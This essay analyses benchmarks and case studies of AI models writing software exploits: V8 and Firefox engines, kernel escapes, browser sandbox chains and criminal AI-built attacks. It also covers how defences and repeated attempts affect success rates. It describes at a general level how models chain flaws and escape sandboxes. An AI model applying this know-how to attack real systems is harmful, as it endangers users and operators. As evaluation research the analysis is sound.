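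Wijayadi and colleagues then rebuilt the 20 programs that Codex had exploited, adding standard defences. These included stack canaries, PIE, checks on common memory operations, and settings that stop the program from running code on the stack or overwriting a table of function addresses. Codex found the flaw in 15 of the 20 programs and exploited two.

The records of individual attempts show that the defences had an effect. In one task the agent could still overflow the stack, but the canary check ended the program before the agent gained control, and the agent found no way around it. The two exploits that still worked corrupted memory that the added defences do not guard. One also depended on addresses in the program's diagnostic messages, which the software might not show to an outsider in normal use.

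It is much less clear how much of the fall from 20 to 2 the defences caused. Wijayadi and colleagues warn that the difference also includes variation in the agent's search and failures in delivering the exploit to the target, so it "does not isolate the effect of hardening alone". Codex recovered the flaw in 18 of these 20 tasks the first time but only 15 the second time, which hints that other factors played a part. The check for a recovered flaw runs on separate copies of the program made for that purpose, so the added defences should have had little direct effect on it, although they may have made the program slightly harder to study.

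### How many would have survived a plain repeat?

Another experiment by Wijayadi and colleagues allows a rough estimate. To see how much extra attempts help, they ran Codex three times on each of 20 tasks without the added defences. The success rate was 11.7% with one attempt, 20.0% with two and 25.0% with three. Because Codex exploited so few of them, these must be largely different tasks from the 20 in the defence test.

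These percentages are possible only if Codex exploited three tasks once each and two tasks twice each. Three runs on each of 20 tasks make 60 runs, and 11.7% of 60 is 7 successes. The 25.0% means that Codex exploited 5 different tasks at least once. The 20.0% is an average over every possible pair of runs on the same task. There are 60 such pairs, so 12 of them contained at least one success.

Each of the 7 successful runs has two other runs on the same task, which gives 14 comparisons. Codex exploited three tasks only once, so the other runs on those tasks all failed. It exploited two tasks twice, so each of those 4 successes has one other success on the same task. A success therefore recurred in 4 of the 14 comparisons, or 2 in 7.

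If the same rate held for the 20 exploited tasks in the defence test, about 6 would have been exploited again in a repeat with nothing changed. With the defences on, 2 were exploited again. By this estimate, the defences cut the number of exploits by about two thirds, not the nine tenths suggested by the raw fall from 20 to 2.

The rate is based on only five tasks that one agent exploited. Even if the rate were exactly 2 in 7, chance alone would leave two or fewer survivors out of 20 about one time in twenty. The counts by themselves are therefore fairly weak evidence that the defences reduced success at all, and the attempt that ended at the canary is more convincing evidence.

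ExploitGym has the same weakness, and its main results provide no repeat rate to correct for it because Wang and colleagues attempted each task only once. If Mythos Preview repeated its successes at Codex's rate of two in seven, a second run without the defences would reproduce about 45 of its 157 exploits, which happens to be the number that survived with the defences on. In that case, the defences might have made no difference to it.

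That is very unlikely, because Mythos Preview appears to be more consistent. Lee and Brumley ran it three times on each flaw in their V8 benchmark, with the engine's defences on throughout. Among the flaws it fully exploited, the median was two successes in three runs. A success would therefore recur between about 40% and 77% of the time, depending on how the individual flaws were spread around that median. At those rates, between 16 and 29 of Mythos Preview's 38 V8 exploits in ExploitGym should succeed again if the test were repeated with nothing changed. With the defences on, 17 succeeded.

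So the defences may have reduced Mythos Preview's success on V8 by less than the full fall from 38 to 17. This estimate applies results from one benchmark to another, and the two use different flaws and set different limits on effort. Exploits against an undefended V8 are also simpler and probably recur more often. If they do, the defences explain more of the fall.

Chance explains the weaker models' results much less well. At a repeat rate of 2 in 7, about 15 of GPT-5.4's 54 exploits should have worked again with the defences on, but only 3 did. The bottom four models should have had about 11 working exploits between them, but had none. Unless almost all their original successes were flukes, the defences stopped these models.

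Retesting only the successes also distorts the results in the other direction. Mythos Preview failed on 741 ExploitGym tasks with the defences off, and Wang and colleagues never retested it on those with the defences on. On a luckier run it might have exploited a few of them, so the 45 is probably lower than the number it would have reached on all 898 tasks with the defences on.

A team could separate the effect of the defences from luck by rerunning the tasks a model had exploited, several times each with the defences on and off, under the same instructions and limits. The runs with the defences off would show how often the successes recur, and the difference between the two sets of runs would be the effect of the defences. Adding a random sample of tasks the model had failed would correct the undercount that comes from rerunning only past successes. Turning on one defence at a time could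 also show which one reduces success most.

The control, a plain repeat with the defences still off, would not be expensive. Codex cost an average of $41.69 on each of the 20 CyberBinGym tasks it exploited, so repeating them once would cost roughly $830. Repeating GPT-5.5's 120 ExploitGym exploits once would cost between about $2,800 and $4,100, depending on how many attempts failed and ran long. Wang and colleagues may already have part of the answer. If their six-hour test of Mythos Preview was a fresh run and not a continuation of the two-hour one, its first two hours were such a repeat, and they would only need to count how many of the original 157 exploits turned up again in that time.

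### Where models stop on V8

Lee and Brumley left V8's defences on because, they argue, removing the heap sandbox changes the capability a test measures. They recorded how far each model got before a barrier stopped it, so they didn't need a second round of tests with the defences switched back on.

The ladder's 16 steps fall into five tiers. In the first, the lowest, the model's input reaches the faulty code, and in the second it triggers the flaw. In the third, the model gains some control over memory inside the V8 heap sandbox, and in the fourth it gains some access to memory outside the sandbox. In the fifth, it redirects the program and finally runs code of its own choosing. For steps that involve control over memory or code, an automatic check runs three attempts, with the memory arranged differently each time, and gives credit only if all three work.

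Lee and Brumley gave every model the developers' fix for each flaw and up to 300 turns per run, where a turn is one round of thinking and one use of a tool. Each model had three runs per flaw, and the table shows on how many of the 41 flaws it reached each tier at least once.

| Model | Triggered the flaw | Some control inside the heap sandbox | Some access outside it | Ran its own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
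| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM 5.1 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Three further models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax M2.7, triggered some of the flaws and got no further.

Mythos Preview was the only model that often escaped the heap sandbox, doing so on 21 of 35 flaws. The five other models in the table gained some control inside it 54 times in total but escaped twice. They usually had turns left when they stalled, so Lee and Brumley doubt that a bigger budget would have helped them escape.

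This supports their objection well. Lee and Brumley judge that an ExploitGym success on undefended V8 corresponds roughly to the middle tier of their ladder, and GPT-5.5's results fit this. It reached the middle tier on 13 flaws here but ran its own code on none, and in ExploitGym its V8 exploits fell from 27 to 3 when the defences came back. The gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 also widens towards the top of the ladder, as it did in ExploitGym with the defences on, and this time luck in a second round cannot explain it.

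Even with the defences on, a model's success rate depends heavily on which flaws are chosen. Mythos Preview exploited 18 of 41 V8 flaws in Lee and Brumley's test, or 44%. In ExploitGym, its V8 exploits still worked with the defences on for 17 of 185 flaws, or 9%. Both tests used the same model, engine and heap sandbox, but Lee and Brumley allowed three runs, gave the model the developers' fix, and chose flaws for which Google offers $10,000 for a working exploit. ExploitGym includes many crashes found by automated testing tools, and some of these may be impossible to exploit.

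The help a model receives can also change its score. With automatic prompts to keep going or submit what it had, Mythos Preview ran its own code on 16 flaws instead of 18, while GPT-5.5 gained control inside the heap sandbox on 22 instead of 13. GPT-5.5 ran its own code on one flaw when it used OpenAI's Codex tool instead of the standard setup. The technology news site The Decoder took higher figures from the benchmark's public leaderboard, where Mythos Preview reached the top tier on 21 flaws and GPT-5.5 on two. More attempts per flaw could explain part of the difference. Lee and Brumley ran the Anthropic models five times but used three of those runs in their paper, and more runs can raise but not lower the number of flaws exploited at least once.

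OpenAI reports that its later model, GPT-6 Astra, got a perfect score on this set of flaws. The flaws and some exploits for them were public, so OpenAI suspected that the model might have seen the answers in training, and it built a new set from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed more recently. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the release, Astra scored 39.0% on the new set. That isn't a whole number of flaws out of 20, so it must be an average over several runs or include partial credit. If OpenAI kept the benchmark's defences in place, as one would expect from a direct port, then the newer flaws lowered Astra's score by about 60 points with no change in the defences. The low score is little reassurance, because OpenAI adds that Astra also found and used two previously unknown vulnerabilities during the work.

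The same commentary gives Astra a score of 42.4% on ExploitGym, which would be about 381 of the 898 tasks. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157, or 17.5%. ExploitGym's main results are for undefended targets, and Astra's figure probably is too. If so, it doesn't show how many of Astra's exploits would still work with the defences on. The share of earlier models' exploits that still worked is a poor guide, because it rose steeply with the strength of the model.

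### Defences on, browser absent

None of these studies measured how the process sandbox affects an exploit that starts from a web page. Lee and Brumley tested V8's JavaScript shell, which runs without a process sandbox. When they write in their abstract that GPT-5.5 "bypassed the sandbox security domain" on one flaw, they mean the V8 heap sandbox. A reader who knows only that browsers have a sandbox could easily think GPT-5.5 had escaped Chrome's process sandbox.

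ExploitGym's V8 tasks use the same shell, but one of the paper's case studies seems inconsistent with that setup. In it, GPT-5.4 exploited a V8 flaw with several defences off, "including ASLR and the V8 heap and renderer sandboxes". Wang and colleagues say the exploit failed once they switched these back on, partly because of the renderer sandbox. Yet their list of switches for V8 contains only ASLR and the heap sandbox, and the standalone shell has no renderer to sandbox. Either the case study is loosely worded or it used a setup that they don't describe elsewhere. The list is the safer guide, and it implies that the 17 V8 exploits by Mythos Preview that still worked with the defences on were not tested against Chrome's process sandbox.

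ExploitGym's kernel tasks come closest to testing an escape. The agent works inside a restricted process on a simulated computer and has to break out through the kernel to read the secret. The process stays restricted even when KASLR and the limits on user namespaces are off. With both defences off, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 22 tasks, and it succeeded again in 8 of those with both on. Mythos Preview succeeded in 12 tasks with them off and in 3 of those with them on.

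These agents started from a much better position than an attacker who has just taken over a browser tab. They could already run their own programs inside the restricted process, and they had a known kernel flaw with an input that triggered it. Chrome's sandbox lets the renderer make very few kinds of system call, so many kernel flaws may be out of reach from there. Wang and colleagues also kept their V8 and kernel tasks separate, so no agent had to use one exploit to get into the browser and another to get out.

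## What happens against software as it is actually shipped?

Evidence on whether AI models can start from a web page and break out of the process sandbox in the browsers people use comes more from case studies than from benchmarks. Some of it is alarming, but the fewest people have been able to check the most alarming claims, partly because publishing a working exploit for an unfixed flaw would give attackers a way to use it.

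The main cases are listed here with the ones that outsiders can check most easily at the top.

| Case | Condition of the target | Who could check the result |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover of FreeBSD file servers by Claude Mythos Preview | As shipped, but the usual defences did not cover the flawed code | Outsiders, because the flaw is public |
| Chrome exploit by Claude Opus, with Discord in mind | An outdated Chrome build | Outsiders, from a published account |
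| Flaws fixed in Firefox 150 | Test builds, sometimes assuming a compromised page process | Mozilla, and outsiders for a sample of reports |
| Outside tests of GPT-6 Astra | Current products, with the sandbox off in the browser case | The evaluator and the affected software makers |
| Browser and operating-system exploits by GPT-6 Astra | A stable browser release and a hardened operating system | OpenAI and the affected software makers |
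| Browser chains by Claude Mythos Preview | All defences on, by Anthropic's account | Anthropic and the affected software makers |
| Criminals' AI-built exploits | Software in everyday use | Google |

### Anthropic's browser chains

In the April launch post, Carlini and colleagues describe an exploit in which Mythos Preview combined four vulnerabilities to escape both the renderer's and the operating system's sandboxes. They also describe a web page, built with the model's help, that lets an attacker write directly to the kernel of any visitor's computer. Another exploit let one website read data from another, such as the visitor's bank. Their description doesn't suggest that this last exploit escaped the process sandbox, but it could do serious harm without escaping.

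It is hard to tell how much of this the model did alone. For several browsers, Mythos Preview found the flaws and gained control over memory by itself. The researchers then worked with it to make the results more severe, and the chain to the kernel came from that later stage. But elsewhere in the post, Carlini and colleagues include a browser sandbox escape among the exploits the model wrote autonomously. They may mean the four-flaw exploit, which may not be the kernel chain. If the two are the same, the descriptions conflict.

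Anthropic did not name the browsers, and the fingerprints it published in place of the exploits are SHA-3 hashes. A hash function turns a file into a short string of characters, and the same file always gives the same string. Nobody knows how to recover a file from its SHA-3 hash, so Anthropic could publish the hashes without helping attackers. Nobody knows how to make two files with the same hash either. When Anthropic releases a file, anyone can therefore check that it is the same one by computing its hash and comparing it with the hash from April.

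A matching hash would prove only that Anthropic had that exact file in April, not what the file does. Carlini and colleagues point out that the files behind the hashes could be empty. To confirm a full exploit chain, somebody would have to install the browser version from that time, leave its default protections on, and run the chain. Even then, they could not tell how much of it a human had written.

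Anthropic promised to replace each hash with the underlying document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maker. For a flaw reported on launch day, 7 April, the deadline is 20 August 2026. On 17 July, the post still showed only hashes for all 15 files, two of them browser exploits. This did not break the promise, but Carlini and colleagues give no reporting dates, so outsiders cannot work out when each deadline falls. The post also describes one more browser exploit than it gives hashes for, unless the four-flaw exploit and the kernel chain are the same.

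As of April, the full chains were known only from Anthropic's account of its own product. Its researchers had the skill to recognise a sandbox escape, and a false claim would have been easy to expose later. These are reasons to take the claim seriously, but they are much weaker evidence than an independent test.

### Linux held and FreeBSD did not

The launch post also reports failures, which are easier to believe because they count against Anthropic's main message. Mythos Preview found many flaws in the Linux kernel that an attacker could trigger over a network, but after several thousand scans of the code it had not turned any of these flaws into a working exploit. Carlini and colleagues attribute this to the kernel's layered defences.

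It did much better when it could already run code on the machine. In nearly a dozen cases, it combined two, three or four Linux flaws to give an ordinary user full control. This is probably because a local program can make many kinds of requests to the kernel and study the replies, while a remote attacker can only send network traffic. Local exploits also matter for browsers, because a full browser exploit chain usually ends with one.

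Another failure involved the software that keeps cloud customers' virtual machines apart on a shared computer. Mythos Preview found a flaw that would let a malicious customer corrupt the host's memory, but it couldn't produce an exploit that took over the host. Carlini and colleagues say the flaw would make it easy to crash the host.

An attacker who repeatedly crashes a company's servers can do serious damage without running any code on them. The worst flaw that Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, lets an attacker crash a machine remotely and repeatedly. The flaw had been in the code for 27 years. The search that found it took about a thousand runs and cost less than $20,000.

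Carlini and colleagues conclude from their Linux results that defences which only make exploitation tedious will lose much of their value, because a model can do tedious work cheaply. They expect hard barriers, such as KASLR, to remain useful. However, some of their own Linux exploits bypass KASLR. This usually requires an additional flaw, which Mythos Preview was sometimes able to find.

Mythos Preview found and exploited a 17-year-old flaw, CVE-2026-4747, in the network file-sharing code of FreeBSD, an operating system often used for servers. The exploit let an attacker anywhere on the internet take complete control of a server running this file-sharing service, without logging in. The model scanned hundreds of files over several hours, and no human helped after the initial request.

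Anthropic left FreeBSD's protections as shipped. FreeBSD ships without KASLR, and its build setting gives stack canaries to some kernel functions but not to the faulty one. Carlini and colleagues admit that, from reading the code, they might have dismissed the flaw as unexploitable because they would have expected a canary to catch it. Only a working exploit showed them that it was exploitable. Reporting "stack canaries on" would have described the system correctly but misled readers about this flaw.

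This is the best supported of Anthropic's exploit claims. The flaw has a public identifier, and Carlini and colleagues report that an independent research company also got Claude Opus 4.6 to exploit it, with human guidance. Only Anthropic's own account supports the claim that Mythos Preview needed no guidance.

### What Mozilla confirmed about Firefox 150

Mozilla is better placed than Anthropic to judge a flaw in Firefox, and it has little reason to exaggerate the number of flaws in its own product. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), Firefox 150 contained fixes for 271 security bugs that Mythos Preview had identified. Mozilla rated 180 of them as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. In all its April releases combined, it fixed 423 security bugs from all sources, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

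The 271 findings were bugs, not exploits. Mozilla's system asked the models to write test cases that reproduced each fault, which got rid of speculative reports. Engineers then rated the bugs largely by their symptoms, as reported by AddressSanitizer, a debugging tool that detects illegal uses of memory. Mozilla generally doesn't build an exploit to check whether an attacker could use a bug. It assumes that certain kinds of memory error could be exploited with enough effort, because wrongly dismissing a bug would leave users exposed and the time needed to build an exploit is better spent fixing more bugs.

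This policy is sensible for a company deciding what to fix, but it means that a "high" rating describes the type of bug and doesn't show what Mythos Preview could do to Firefox users. Mozilla adds that a single high-rated bug is usually not enough to compromise Firefox, because of the process sandbox and other layers of defence.

Mozilla does not say how many of the 271 concerned the process sandbox. It published twelve reports from its recent fixes. Four describe ways for a compromised page process to attack Firefox's privileged main process, although one of these would work only alongside a hypothetical flaw in an image decoder. Another report concerns RLBox, a separate sandbox that Firefox puts around third-party libraries inside a process. The twelve reports are not a reliable basis for estimating how many of the 271 were process sandbox escapes, because Mozilla calls its selection "somewhat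 arbitrary" and used other models besides Mythos Preview.

The official list of fixes also leaves the number uncertain. In its advisory for Firefox 150, Mozilla (2026) lists some flaws individually, including a sandbox escape that its fuzzing team found by feeding the browser automatically generated input. But it groups most of the bugs its staff found, with or without AI, into three entries covering a total of 316 bugs.

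When the models looked for sandbox escapes, Mozilla let them change Firefox's source code as long as the changed code ran only inside the sandboxed process. This simulates an attacker who has already taken over that process, a shortcut that Mozilla's bounty rules also allow. A real attacker would first need an exploit of the kind Anthropic's shell test measured. The shell test and Mozilla's reports cover different halves of a full chain, and neither shows the halves joined. Still, Mozilla's reports make Anthropic's claim of a complete browser chain more plausible, because they confirm that models can find flaws in the half the shell test left out.

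Mozilla also found that one of its existing defences worked. Researchers had previously escaped the process sandbox several times by tampering with basic JavaScript objects in the main process, so Mozilla froze those objects by default instead of fixing each case separately. When its engineers later read the models' logs, they found many attempts to escape this way, which the change had blocked. Benchmark scores rarely show this, because a failed attempt usually counts as zero whether a strong defence stopped the model or the model made a mistake.

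### An old copy of Chrome inside Discord

Browsers usually update themselves soon after a fix comes out, but the ones built into many desktop apps don't. Discord, Slack and Notion all use Electron, a toolkit that bundles a copy of Chromium with each app, and that copy is often weeks or months behind Google's latest version. Flaws that Google has already fixed in Chrome can therefore remain in the app.

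Hacktron's *I Let Claude Opus Write a Chrome Exploit*, written shortly after the Mythos Preview launch, checked five such apps on one computer. Four had the process sandbox on, but Discord's main window had no sandbox, and its Chromium was nine major versions out of date. Discord was the easiest target because a full exploit chain needed two flaws there and three in the other apps.

Claude Opus built an exploit from flaws that were already public. The project took a week, $2,283 in model fees, and about 20 hours of human help. Claude tried 27 approaches that failed before finding one that worked. The exploit opened the computer's calculator, which is a standard, harmless way to prove that an attacker could run any program.

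The author did not teach Claude about V8 or touch the debugger, but did notice when Claude was making no progress, end hopeless sessions, steer it towards more promising flaws, and choose the public flaw that got past the V8 heap sandbox. Hacktron calls this work "purely operational", which seems too modest. Someone without experience of browser exploits would have struggled to tell a promising flaw from a dead end. The case is good evidence that a specialist with a general-purpose model can build such an exploit cheaply, but much weaker evidence that a beginner could.

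Hacktron acknowledges that an attacker would also need a separate flaw in Discord's website to deliver the exploit to users. And the target in the technical account, which Claude wrote, differs from the one in the introduction. It is Chrome for Testing, a version of the browser for developers, which loaded the malicious page from the same computer. Its version number is close to that of the browser in Discord but not identical. So the published record doesn't document an exploit against the Discord app as people install it.

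The absence of a sandbox still means something different here than in Anthropic's Firefox test. Discord had shipped its main window without a process sandbox, so testing without one was realistic for Discord, though it would have been unrealistic for Slack. The author guessed, with about 60% confidence, that a few thousand dollars and enough supervision would also be enough to break into Claude Desktop, which had its sandbox on, but ran out of patience before trying.

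Even a browser that updates itself can be out of date. Claude's exploit for the first flaw worked on the author's everyday copy of Chrome because the author had not yet clicked the update button.

### What OpenAI's Critical level rests on

By September 2026, OpenAI was also claiming full browser compromise, with a more detailed account of the target. The claim was part of its case for rating GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, which the company uses to decide what safeguards a dangerous capability requires.

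A model reaches Critical if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working exploits for them. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish when given only a general goal. In August, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out this level for Astra. On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to reach Critical.

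The most relevant evidence is in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The company's experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser, standard research tools, web access and up to 64 helper agents. They supervised for safety and checked the results, but were not allowed to offer ideas or steer the research. After 29 hours, Astra had found several previously unknown flaws and built an exploit chain that ran code outside the sandbox.

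The experts then discovered that the build they had provided lacked some of the protections in the public version of the browser. They asked Astra to adapt its exploit to the official stable release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours.

This accident comes close to a before-and-after test on a whole browser. The missing protections made the first result easier to reach, but Astra got the same result once they were restored. The adaptation would have counted as a failure under a two-hour limit like ExploitGym's. However, this is only one case, OpenAI does not name the missing protections, and other differences between the builds may account for some of the 12 hours. The episode is also a warning to testers, because even specialists who meant to attack a hardened browser began with a weaker one.

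Astra went from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system in less than 12 hours. OpenAI has given differing accounts of how. On 1 September, it wrote that Astra had combined multiple vulnerabilities, but in the system card two days later, it wrote that Astra had found several and used one. The attacker gains the same control either way, but a system that can be taken over through one flaw is weaker than one that requires several.

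OpenAI withheld the names of both products but reported the flaws to their makers, who can therefore check the claims. Other people have little evidence with which to check them. In its August advisory for Firefox 154, Mozilla (2026) credits an OpenAI researcher with flaws in the JavaScript engine but does not connect them with Astra or AI, so the advisory is not evidence that Firefox was the browser in OpenAI's test. OpenAI updated the system card on three dates later in September, and none of the logged changes concerned these exploits.

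Outside testing supports the claim that Astra is much stronger than its predecessor but does not confirm its success against hardened targets. Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models' ability to attack computers, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for the earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The evaluators planted no flaws. Astra solved 63% of the challenges rated easy, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. Neither model solved any of the seven challenges in the top category.

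In one challenge, Astra found a flaw in a common browser's JavaScript engine and ran code in the affected process. Irregular had disabled the browser's content sandbox. Its report explains directly below the result that a complete attack would need another exploit to escape the sandbox. Anthropic's Firefox test had the same limitation, but Irregular discloses it sooner.

Some of Astra's other successes did not require such an escape. It exploited a flaw in the latest release of a widely used database system and could then run commands with the database server's privileges. An attacker would need network access to the server, but could then reach everything the database program can, which on many servers is the most valuable thing they hold. On an up-to-date phone, Astra found that an app with permission to read text messages could also change and delete them. These results are better evidence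 about ordinary products than a shell exploit is, because the attacker gets something of value without needing a further flaw.

Irregular nevertheless saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. This doesn't directly contradict OpenAI, because the targets may have been different and Irregular doesn't say what it counted as fully hardened or how long its attempts lasted. But it leaves OpenAI as the only source of evidence for success against hardened targets. The public part of that evidence covers one browser and one operating system, which is weak support for the word "many" in the definition. OpenAI also considered benchmark results, and it had good reason to err on the side of caution, since classifying a model too low could leave it with inadequate safeguards.

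### What criminals have used

Researchers carried out all of these attacks under controlled conditions. Evidence of criminals using AI-built exploits is newer and comes mainly from Google.

On 11 May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) disclosed a zero-day exploit that criminals had developed for a popular open-source tool for managing computers through a web page. The exploit let an attacker skip two-factor authentication, the extra check after a password, according to The Hacker News' *Hackers Used AI to Develop First Known Zero-Day 2FA Bypass* (2026). Google's analysts had high confidence that an AI model had helped to find the flaw and write the exploit. Part of their evidence was the style of the code, including long explanatory comments and an invented severity score, which is reasonable but indirect evidence of AI use.

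Unlike the browser chains, the exploit required a valid username and password. It relied on a mistaken assumption in the program's logic rather than memory corruption, so address randomisation, canaries and process sandboxes would have made no difference. The Hacker News notes that AI models are especially good at spotting such flaws.

It is unclear whether the exploit harmed anyone. The group had planned to use it on a large scale, but SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that mistakes in the exploit's implementation probably interfered with that plan. Google believes its own discovery may have prevented the attack. The tool's maker has since fixed the flaw.

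In a case from November, Google found an exposed server on which an attacker was running exploit_agent, a system of several AI agents. Kumari reports in *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats* that the system compared software before and after security updates, worked out what the updates had fixed, wrote exploits for those flaws and launched them without human intervention. The server also held scripts for exploring a victim's network and keeping access to it. Google concluded from the server's activity that the operator was interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

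*Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) makes clear that the system used n-days, flaws that the makers had already patched. It therefore depended on victims who had not installed the update, much as the Discord experiment depended on an old copy of Chrome. *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) describes the attacks as real, which makes this stronger evidence of criminal use than the May case, but it is not evidence that criminals have an AI-built browser chain. A website's server has no browser sandbox for the attacker to escape, and a known flaw on a server that nobody has updated can be enough.

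Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reports that automated attack tools trade stealth for speed and leave noisy traces, which gives security staff a chance to notice the attack.

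## When does a result without the sandbox overstate the risk?

A test without the sandbox covers only part of an attack, so whether its result overstates the risk depends on the missing parts and on who the attacker is. An attacker who takes over a browser's page process gains fairly little if they can't escape the process sandbox, but one who already has a working escape could gain control of the victim's files.

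### Multiplying the steps

An attack that begins on a web page has to get code running in the page's process and then escape the process sandbox. Taking over the operating system may require another step. The probability that everything works is a product:

P(full chain) = P(code execution) × P(escape, given code execution) × P(takeover, given both)

In an invented example, a model gets its code running in the page's process in 72% of attempts, about the rate Mythos Preview achieved in the Firefox shell, but fails to escape the sandbox.

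| Chance of escape once the code is running | Chance that the attack succeeds |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 3.6% |
| 100%, because the attacker already has an escape | 72% |

All three rows are consistent with the same demonstration. The 72% is an upper limit on how often this attack can work, and the true rate could be anywhere below it.

The word "given" in the formula matters because multiplying two separately measured averages can produce the wrong answer. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, show this with a hidden factor that determines the outcome of every step. Suppose one browser release in twenty has a mistake that makes both the engine and the sandbox easy to beat, and all other releases resist both. A tester who tried each step separately on random releases would find a 5% success rate for each and multiply the two to get 0.25%.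 The true chance of getting through both is 5%, twenty times higher.

It is safer to follow the same flaws through every step, as Lee and Brumley did on V8. Mythos Preview triggered 37 of their 41 flaws (90%). It gained some control inside the V8 heap sandbox on 35 of those 37 (95%), got some access to memory outside the sandbox on 21 of those 35 (60%), and ran its own code on 18 of those 21 (86%). Multiplying these rates gives 44%, or 18 of the 41 flaws.

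If the test had ended at control inside the heap sandbox, Mythos Preview would have scored 85% and GPT-5.5 32%. Their actual rates of running code were 44% and zero. Stopping early would have roughly doubled Mythos Preview's score and credited GPT-5.5 for an attack it never completed, so no standard discount can correct for a missing step.

The conditional rates are also easy to get wrong. Lee and Brumley write that once Mythos Preview had control inside the heap sandbox, its chance of getting out was "essentially 1", but they base this on the 21 flaws where it did get out, which makes success almost certain by definition. Over all 35 flaws, the rate is 60%.

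### What happens when the attacker tries again

An attacker with an AI model can try many times, so a small chance of success per attempt can become a large chance overall. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At 3.6% per attempt, the attacker has a 52% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts and a 97% chance in 100.

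This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and that each has the same chance of success. The 5% escape rate could instead mean that one target in twenty has a flaw the model can always use to escape, and the other nineteen have none. A single attempt on a random target would still succeed 3.6% of the time, but repeated attempts on that target would soon stop helping, because the chance of success can't exceed 5%.

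| Attempts | Every attempt has a 5% chance of escape | One target in twenty allows escape | No target allows escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6% | 3.6% | 0% |
| 20 | 52% | 5% | 0% |
| 100 | 97% | 5% | 0% |

*Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026), a theoretical paper from the company Bud Ecosystem, proves that however many attempts an attacker makes, the share of targets compromised cannot exceed the share on which the model has any chance of success. When targets differ in difficulty, a calculation based on the average success rate overstates how much repeated attempts help.

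The paper also constructs two cases with the same average success rate, 10%, and the same correlation between attempts. With unlimited attempts, the attacks eventually succeed against every target in one case but only 53% of targets in the other. A tester therefore cannot use the average and correlation from a short test to predict where success will level off.

Even without a limit on how many problems repeated attempts can solve, progress can be slow. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) shows that if some problems are much harder than others, halving the remaining failures can require multiplying the number of attempts by a fixed factor, rather than adding a fixed number of attempts as it would if all the problems were equally hard.

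In Lee and Brumley's data, Mythos Preview had three runs on each of the 41 flaws and reached memory outside the heap sandbox in 41 of the 123 runs, or one third. If every run had the same independent chance of success, as the formula assumes, three runs per flaw should have produced at least one success on about 29 flaws, but Mythos Preview succeeded on 21. The formula already overestimated the number after three attempts, probably because some of the flaws were much harder than others.

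However, the formula can understate what an attacker can do, because it treats every attempt as starting from scratch. An attacker can install the target browser on their own machine and work on one step until it is solved, without the victim seeing any of the failures. Once the engine exploit works, the attacker can keep it and use every further attempt to work on the sandbox escape.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate how much it matters whether an attacker keeps their progress after a failure. In their model, an attempt is one try at one step. With two steps, each with a 5% chance of success, and 100 attempts, the attacker has about a 21% chance of finishing if each failure sends them back to the beginning. The chance is about 96% if they keep the steps they have completed.

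Whether failures erase progress also affects how reassuring a test with no successes can be. In one of Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues' examples, a tester tries each of four steps ten times and never succeeds. The tester can then conclude with 97.5% confidence that the risk of a completed attack is 1% or less for at least 169 attempts if failures erase progress, but for only ten attempts if progress is kept.

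These guarantees assume that a model's chance of success from a prepared starting point is at least as high as in a real attack. The paper notes that the tests do not check this. Combining the Firefox shell result with Mozilla's sandbox reports, which assume an already compromised page process, requires a similar assumption. But a process that an exploit has just taken over may be unstable, and the attacker may have only moments before it crashes.

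### Three claims from one score

Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes a 1955 definition by the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl, who say this becomes an issue whenever people interpret a test as a measure of something they cannot measure directly. Exploit tests raise this issue too. Testers can see whether the model read the secret file, but most people care about what that implies about the model's skill or the danger to their own computers.

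*Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023) explains the psychologist Samuel Messick's view that researchers should validate the conclusions people draw from a score, more than the test itself. This approach suits the Firefox result because people can use the same 72.4% to support claims about skill, progress or the rate of real attacks. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

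The result is valid as a claim about skill. Mythos Preview can turn some flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into running code when the engine has no process sandbox around it. The missing sandbox doesn't weaken this claim, because the claim is only about an engine running without one.

Treating the 72.4% as the model's general ability to exploit browser engines overstates the risk. Jo and Wilson (2025) argue in *Position* that a benchmark score is always an inference and depends on a theory of what it means to be capable at a task. Here the theory would have to treat the flaws in the test as interchangeable samples of engine flaws, which they were not, because the score depended so much on two of them.

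Failures are harder to interpret than successes. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes having a capability from showing it on a particular occasion. Wang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early because they had classified a flaw as unexploitable. This may partly explain why Opus 4.7 exploited fewer flaws than the older Opus 4.6.

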